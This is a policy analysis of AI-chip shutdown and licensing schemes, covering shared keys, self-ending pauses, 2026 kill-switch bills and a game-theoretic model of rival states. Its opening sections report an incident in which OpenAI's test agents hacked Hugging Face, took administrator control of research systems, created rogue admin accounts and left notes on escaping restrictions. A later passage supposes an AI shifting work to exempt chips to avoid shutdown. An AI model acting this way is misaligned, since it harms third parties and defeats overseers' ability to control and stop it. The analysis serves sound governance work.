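Detection took nine days from the start of the intrusion. OpenAI then decided much faster, stopping the tests soon after it began investigating the alert. Shutting down the model family took about three more days, and a little-used version went unnoticed for another six days.

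A chip shutdown on 20 July could not have protected Hugging Face, because the intrusion had ended a week earlier. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company had detected the intrusion and responded without knowing whose agents were responsible. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, add that somebody had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed anything. Weekly licences would also have been slower than OpenAI's own staff, because some chips would have kept running until 27 July.

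An earlier alarm might have helped, but only if the shutdown mechanism was fast. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Even if key holders had stopped renewing weekly licences at the start, only about 8% of the chips would have stopped by the end of those 13 hours. A stop order or ten-minute licences could have interrupted the attack if somebody had noticed it and decided to act within a few hours.

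Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports early warning signs, and Satter and colleagues describe notes in which an agent explained how other agents could escape OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Better monitoring would therefore have helped more in July than any change to the chips.

The incident does give one reason for a shutdown mechanism outside the operator's control. By 19 July agents had gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems, and staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI regained control, but if it had failed, it might have needed a way to stop the chips that didn't depend on the systems the agents had taken over. Expiring licences would provide one, because agents that controlled the network could not forge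 a renewal.

Cutting the electricity would also work and needs no new hardware. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) grade each way of restricting AI by how ready the technology is. They give data-centre controls their highest grade, meaning that no technical obstacle remains, and mechanisms inside chips their lowest, which covers technologies without a working prototype. They consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system that runs only in data centres.

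An AI system that had spread to personal computers would be much harder to shut down. Barnett and colleagues list shutting down parts of the electricity grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyber weapons as subjects for research, and say it is unclear whether any such shutdown is feasible. Licences on data-centre chips would not help much, because the AI system would be running on machines that don't need licences.

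### Pauses that end by themselves

One compromise is to make a shutdown easier to start than to extend. Two of the five holders might be able to shut chips down for 72 hours, after which the chips would restart unless three holders voted for an extension. An independent review would follow every shutdown.

On the earlier assumptions, requiring two holders to start a pause would stop the chips in 91% of real emergencies. It would also allow a false pause about once in five years, but that pause would last at most three days, so owners would lose about 0.6 days of computing a year on average. If a single holder could start a pause, owners would lose about 15 days a year. Holders would have more time to decide whether to extend a pause, which should improve that decision. If each holder had a 90% chance of reaching the right view within 72 hours, at least three would vote to extend a justified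 pause 99% of the time.

The limit needs a rule against repeated pauses, since two holders could otherwise start a new one every three days. Pausing the same chips again within a month could require three holders to agree.

If a pause ends automatically after three days, an attacker who cut the holders off from one another for that long could get the chips restarted during the emergency. Requiring a vote to restart would prevent this, but it would let three uncooperative holders turn a short pause into a permanent shutdown. A longer pause, perhaps a week, would make the attack harder but false alarms more expensive.

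Something must also enforce the 72-hour limit on a stop. Petrie's licence blocks have no clock, so the holders' signing computers would have to enforce it, and two holders who wanted a longer stop could keep theirs switched off. If a renewal needed four of the five signatures, that would keep the chips stopped. If it needed only three, the other three holders could restart the chips, but then two holders could not start a stop just by refusing to sign. They would need the separate stop order, and the chip or its guarantee processor would need a reliable clock to detect when the order had lapsed.

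The review would have to be independent of the people who voted. After the July intrusion, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what its agents had done, and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI limited the study to 7–13 July, so their 91-page report, published on 26 August, left out the warning signs in the preceding weeks and the company's slow response. A review of a chip pause would be more useful if the reviewers chose which period to examine.

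### Emergency powers proposed in 2026

Legislators in several countries proposed shutdown powers in 2026, though none of the proposals would split the decision among key holders. The most detailed is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. Before ordering a company to limit or shut down an AI system, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Companies would have to build the means of shutting down their own models and carry out the orders themselves, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

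An order would take effect immediately. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Meanwhile it would have to obey or face fines of up to $20 million a day. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. It also sets no expiry date for orders, so a mistaken or abusive order would not end automatically.

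The bill might not have covered the July intrusion, because it excludes incidents that occur within "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test, but they attacked a company that had no part in it, so lawyers could argue either way. A company would also have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so OpenAI could have waited until 4 August, counting from 20 July.

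Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a power immediately, and far more likely to use it wrongly. The July dates support his point about speed. Reason's suggestion that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to that incident is weaker, because the bill's printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI admitted its role.

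A British proposal would require more checks before a shutdown. In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, as a last resort. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* gives the wording. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, the government would have to give operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court. Operators would have to hold regular emergency exercises and, after a shutdown, fix the problem before restarting. The government had not endorsed the plan, but a Liberal Democrat peer, Tim Clement-Jones, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September.

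Advance notice of a shutdown would be valuable to a hospital but nearly useless against an attack that takes 13 hours. In such a case, ministers could presumably give very short notice, and the court would review the shutdown afterwards. Regular exercises may be the most useful part of the plan for chip licensing, since they would show how long key holders take to answer and which services fail when the chips stop.

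In Australia, the independent MP Andrew Gee introduced a bill on 7 September that would require shutdown mechanisms in some advanced AI systems. It would also stop construction of new AI data centres until Parliament established safeguards. The Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026) reports that Parliament had not scheduled further debate on the bill.

### Stopping every chip or only some

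Stopping only the dangerous chips requires knowing which ones they are. Between 16 and 20 July, the public knew that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face but not who had made the agents. Key holders who wanted to act in those four days would have had to choose between stopping every chip they controlled and stopping none.

Shutting down all licensed chips would have been a poor choice even if the attack had still been under way. Hugging Face said it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, so a global shutdown could have disabled the victim's defences, while attackers using unlicensed chips or personal computers would have kept their AI. A global shutdown makes most sense when the dangerous system is known to need large numbers of licensed chips and nobody can find those chips in time.

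From 20 July a targeted shutdown was possible, but choosing the target would have been difficult. The internal research model caused most of the damage, so the holders might have stopped only the chips running that model. But on 19 July agents based on a different internal model had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems using material that earlier agents had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, had taken part in the intrusion too. Stopping all the company's research chips would have covered both internal models and the version that OpenAI missed until 29 July, while leaving the public service running. That would require research chips to be kept separate from the rest, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, and somebody outside the company would need a list of them.

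Any shutdown that reached the chips serving the public would affect hospitals, banks and power companies. The American bill would have officials consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write its rules. Its list of possible measures includes moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version helps if the problem is one model, but not if the chips have stopped. A hospital would then need backup machines that the order didn't cover, or staff who could do the work without AI.

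Exempting hospital chips from every shutdown would be simpler, but it would give a dishonest developer, or an AI system trying to avoid a shutdown, a reason to move its work onto those chips. The exempt chips would need their own limits, much like a FlexHEG's baseline ruleset. Barnett and colleagues also recommend fail-safe mechanisms in the services that depend on AI, so that a failure in a power grid or stock market doesn't spread.

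Restarting after a global stop would take time as well. The million chips in Petrie's example would need a billion new licences before they could all work again, and signing them at the usual rate would take 12 hours. The holders would need spare signing capacity, or an agreement to restart hospitals' chips before those of AI laboratories.

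## What shared keys leave to chip makers and their governments

A licence determines only whether a chip with a lock may run. Chip makers and governments still decide, without any key holder's signature, who can buy the chip, who will repair it and what happens to the building it sits in.

### Power that no signature controls

A chip's designer chooses which public keys the factory prints into it, and could secretly add one of its own. Joint design reviews and sampling of finished chips would make that harder. Aarne and Petrie also suggest locking the factory's machines so they can make only the approved guarantee processor unless an international body's representative authorises a change. They propose paying intelligence agencies to try to corrupt the production process, so inspectors could find its weak points. But these measures protect only the chips in production. The designer could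 build the next generation with different keys or no lock at all, and the key holders couldn't prevent it.

Key holders also can't make anyone sell or repair a chip. Suppose five governments license a Brazilian hospital's chips, and Nvidia then refuses to replace the ones that fail or to supply new drivers. The licences would stay valid, but the hospital would gradually lose computing capacity. FlexHEG could reduce part of the vendor's power, because its guarantee processor could block a harmful update before it reached the AI chip, but it couldn't make the vendor write a security fix.

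US lawmakers are already trying to use repairs as leverage against Chinese chip factories. Negotiators have accepted the Match Act for the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the Match Act would require companies such as ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines, including ones their customers already own.

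Aarne and Petrie mention that spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc can make advanced chips alone could weaken a supplier's power. No country has the whole chain at home now, but spreading it further would give more states the means to halt production, much as a higher signing threshold gives more holders a veto.

Export rules can also apply to chips that customers already have. Under the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access, a data-centre operator may need a US licence to start using covered chips already on its site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A Malaysian operator could therefore have operating licences signed by every key holder and still break US law by taking on such a customer without a US licence. Nvidia plans to apply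 the new rules to GPU servers worldwide (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), so an operator that ignored them might lose its supplier too. None of the proposals for shared keys would limit such rules. States could promise in a treaty not to embargo one another's licensed chips, but only political pressure would enforce the promise.

The state where a data centre stands can cut off its electricity or take it over. Shared keys can't protect a hospital from its own government, though they can make seized chips less useful if enough key holders refuse to renew the licences. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring exported chips to have a tamper response in case a government seizes them. Erasing the memory would protect the AI models on the chips, but the owner would still lose the hardware. The tamper response might not be triggered if a government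 left the machines alone and ordered the staff to keep working.

### Chips without a lock

Licences have no effect on chips that makers sold before adding a lock. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips, starting with the makers' sales records. Makers would recall some of the chips to add the lock, and inspectors would check that nobody was gathering the rest into large clusters. Aarne and Petrie expect the census to find nearly all of the chips, because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most data-centre chips. They would probably exempt gaming cards, because they think anyone buying enough of them for a large cluster would attract attention.

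However, sales records are a poor guide to smuggled chips. If all the chips that Tavenner estimates were smuggled into China were as powerful as an H100, they would be enough for four typical frontier training systems. Aarne and Petrie accept that nobody could prove a government had no secret data centre. They would rely on intelligence agencies to search for such sites, as those agencies have done for undeclared nuclear facilities.

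New Chinese chips are a harder problem because China can make them without any key holder's consent. Aarne and Petrie expect that governments would have to keep renegotiating which chips need a guarantee processor. The Match Act would instead restrict the machines that Chinese factories can buy. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues, which found that very strict export controls can speed up the rival's own development. If Chinese chips came without locks and took over the Chinese market, a shutdown would mostly affect the countries that had accepted locks.

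### Handing over control

Locks on AI chips would probably begin under American control, because US export rules create much of the demand for them. Petrie and colleagues sketch how control might then spread. Companies would add security features to protect valuable AI models, and Washington would then require those features in some foreign data centres. Later, perhaps after a serious accident, major governments would set up an international body to oversee the system and review its design. Petrie and colleagues don't explain how Washington would prove that it had given up its own key.

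If the United States passed its licence key to five governments and destroyed its own device in front of witnesses, it might still have a copy made years earlier. The United States couldn't use that copy to stop anyone's chips, because the five governments could go on signing licences. A French hospital could therefore accept an unproven handover more easily than China could, since China would worry that the United States might use the copy to keep American laboratories running through a pause that both countries had agreed to.

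An update that made chips reject the American key would make any leftover copy useless. Each chip could attest that it had installed the update and couldn't return to the earlier firmware, and other governments would compare the replies with the census. If the census listed a million chips and only 990,000 confirmed the update, the other 10,000 might be broken, or they might be in a secret American data centre, still accepting the old key. Other governments would also have to trust the chips' attestation keys, which the American maker installed. And if the maker could still sign firmware alone, its government could order it to reverse the change with another update.

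None of this works when the factory has printed the licence key into the silicon. It would be simpler to generate the key jointly before making any chips, with enough foreign holders that the American ones could never sign alone.

Washington would have to want to share the keys, and sole control is valuable because it would let the United States exempt its own laboratories from a limit and threaten other countries with a cutoff. But China has no reason to install a lock that only Washington can open. Sharing the keys might persuade China to accept locks on its own chips, which would give American officials some assurance that a limit on training applied to both sides. It would also stop a later president from abruptly abandoning the limit, and would give foreign buyers less reason to look for other suppliers.

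Washington could get the most in return for sharing control while other countries still depend on its chips, but sole control is also most valuable to it then, which makes a deal harder to reach. Aarne and Petrie point out that states that are behind in AI also have a reason to bargain early, since a rival's progress could erode their military and economic strength.

The US government has given up a related kind of control before. In March 2014 it announced that it would end its supervision of ICANN's work on the internet's naming system, and its contract with ICANN lapsed on 1 October 2016. It had said that it wouldn't accept a replacement led by governments. However, its role was mostly clerical, and both sites that store the internet's root key stayed in the United States. The government would find it much harder to give up a key that could stop foreign data centres.

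### When rivals would keep an agreement

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rival powers would keep an agreement on AI. Each can comply or secretly break the agreement to gain a lead. If one cheats, the other finds out and abandons the agreement too, and they race.

Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning the race is worth *W*. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. Let *D* be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the side that cheated first wins if it doesn't. On average, cheating first is worth:

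*W* × (1 − *D*) × *p*

Neither side gains by cheating if this is less than 1. The agreement is therefore stable when:

*p* < 1 / (*W* × (1 − *D*))

In the main example, *W* is 1.5 and *D* is 10%, so the limit is 1 / 1.35, or 74%. A state therefore gains from cheating only if its odds of winning are about three to one or better. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that mainly want to keep what they have, which would put *W* near 1, and states that value every extra resource equally, which would put it between 2 and 10. The 10% draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raised the figure because a race without any agreement should be more dangerous, and because the survey probably left out smaller disasters. Both numbers are educated guesses, and the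 result depends heavily on *W*.

| Value of winning (*W*) | Limit on *p* if *D* is 5% | If *D* is 10% | If *D* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 4 | 26% | 28% | 36% |

Between evenly matched rivals, the side that cheats first should have at least a 50% chance of winning. No agreement between them would hold under the values in the bottom row.

Aarne and Petrie also state that an agreement is stable whatever the value of *p* if *D* is greater than 1/*W*. This seems to be a mistake, because their inequality gives 1 − 1/*W*. The two thresholds are equal when *W* is 2, but when *W* is 4, the published threshold is a 25% risk of catastrophe and the one from the inequality is 75%.

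They use the model to compare chips that only verify with chips that enforce rules. If chips only verify, a state that catches its rival cheating can start racing at once, which keeps *p* near 50%. With *D* at 10%, the agreement holds as long as winning is worth less than about 2.2. If chips enforce rules, a state that has secretly found a way around them can race ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted. If that raised *p* to 90%, the agreement would fail once winning was worth more than about 1.2. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification to be more stable in most cases. The exception would be if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, which they don't find very plausible at present.

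They admit several simplifications, and correcting them tends to make agreements less stable. States would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to 68%. A state with a large lead could also slow down and take more care, which would lower *D* and make cheating more attractive.

One side may also be more likely to win the race. Aarne and Petrie say that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join an agreement. With the values in their main example, racing would be worth 1.08 to that state, so it would stay out unless its rival offered concessions or the state put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%.

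Mistrust is a bigger problem. Suppose *p* is 70%, with *W* and *D* as in the main example. Cheating first is worth 0.945, which is less than the 1 each side gets if both comply, so a state that trusts its rival does better to comply. But a state that is cheated gets only 0.405, so one that thought its rival was more than about 9% likely to cheat first would do better to cheat first itself. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which cooperation is the best choice only for players who are confident that the others will cooperate too. Two governments that have just discovered an unregistered data centre may not be that confident.

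Real violations also vary in seriousness, from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden AI system, and the model does not include a third power.

### Five views of what to build

People who want to start building shared control now worry mainly about time. Petrie and colleagues expect strong physical security and good verification software to take several years, so governments would have to start before they were sure they needed them. But joint control of the keys is less developed than the lock, so a lock built in a hurry would probably start with a single key holder, who might never give up sole control.

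Others would only require chips to report their location, which is cheap and need not stop anyone's work. These reports would help enforce export controls but could not support a safety agreement, because a chip in an approved building may still be training a forbidden model.

Verification without enforcement would let owners prove what their chips had done. IFP compares it to the odometer, which let people selling used cars prove how far the cars had been driven. A developer could prove that a model had passed a safety test without handing the model to an auditor. But proof does little against owners who don't fear punishment, and Petrie and colleagues give terrorist groups and powerful states as examples. Owners can rely most on a promise not to enforce anything when they can refuse firmware updates.

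Inspectors could start work without any new chips. Ansari argues that governments should, like nuclear inspectors, aim for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, because perfectly tamper-proof chips are unrealistic. Petrie and colleagues concede that simpler methods might make FlexHEG unnecessary if the main states trusted one another enough. Without that trust, inspectors must choose between seeing too little to be sure and seeing secrets that no state wants to reveal, and they can't visit sites that nobody has found.

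Some critics oppose building any governance mechanisms into chips. Castro objects mostly on grounds of trust and competitiveness. Ansari thinks the strongest objection comes from Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control over the world's computing infrastructure. Aarne and Petrie think it unlikely that anyone will train the most powerful models on large numbers of home computers, so controls on data centres would still matter. Leaving chips alone would avoid creating a new way to cut people off. Governments would still have export bans and power cuts, which they can already use without anyone's permission.

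### Six arrangements compared

The first five arrangements in the table use operating licences, with a public key that the factory prints into the chip. The allied quorum and the group of blocs each need three of five holders to sign. A one-sided release means one party secretly licenses chips the others want stopped. A lost key means one holder has lost its key or share and every backup.

| Arrangement | Enforces a safety agreement? | Prevents a one-sided shutdown? | Prevents a one-sided release? | Survives a lost key? | Acts fast? |
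|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor alone | No, rivals wouldn't trust it | No | No | No | Yes |
| United States alone | On other countries, but not on itself | No | No | No | Yes |
| Allied quorum | On buyers, but not on China's own chips | Yes, if the allies are independent | Yes, if the allies are independent | Yes, up to two | Fairly fast |
| US–China 2-of-2 | Yes, if both countries' chips have locks | No, either can refuse to sign | Yes | No | Fast to stop, slow to restart |
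| Several blocs | Yes, if every chip-making bloc joins | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to two | Slow |
| Verification only | Detects cheating but can't stop it | Yes | No, owners can run anything | Yes, the chips keep running | Slow, since states must agree on a response |

The allied quorum and the group of blocs have the same number of key holders and the same approval threshold, so their ratings differ because of who holds the keys. Washington might be able to pressure three allies into refusing a licence, but it would struggle to do the same to three blocs that included China.

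A US–China arrangement would protect best against secret exemptions, but it would serve a hospital in Brazil poorly, because the hospital's chips would stop if either government refused to sign. Of the six arrangements, only verification gives nobody a new way to stop those chips, and it also could not stop a dangerous training run.

The group of blocs does well on everything except speed, and a rule that let two key holders start a 72-hour pause would help it act faster. The group is also the hardest option to set up, because every bloc that makes advanced chips would have to put locks on its own chips. The United States could still refuse to sell new chips to any of the other members.
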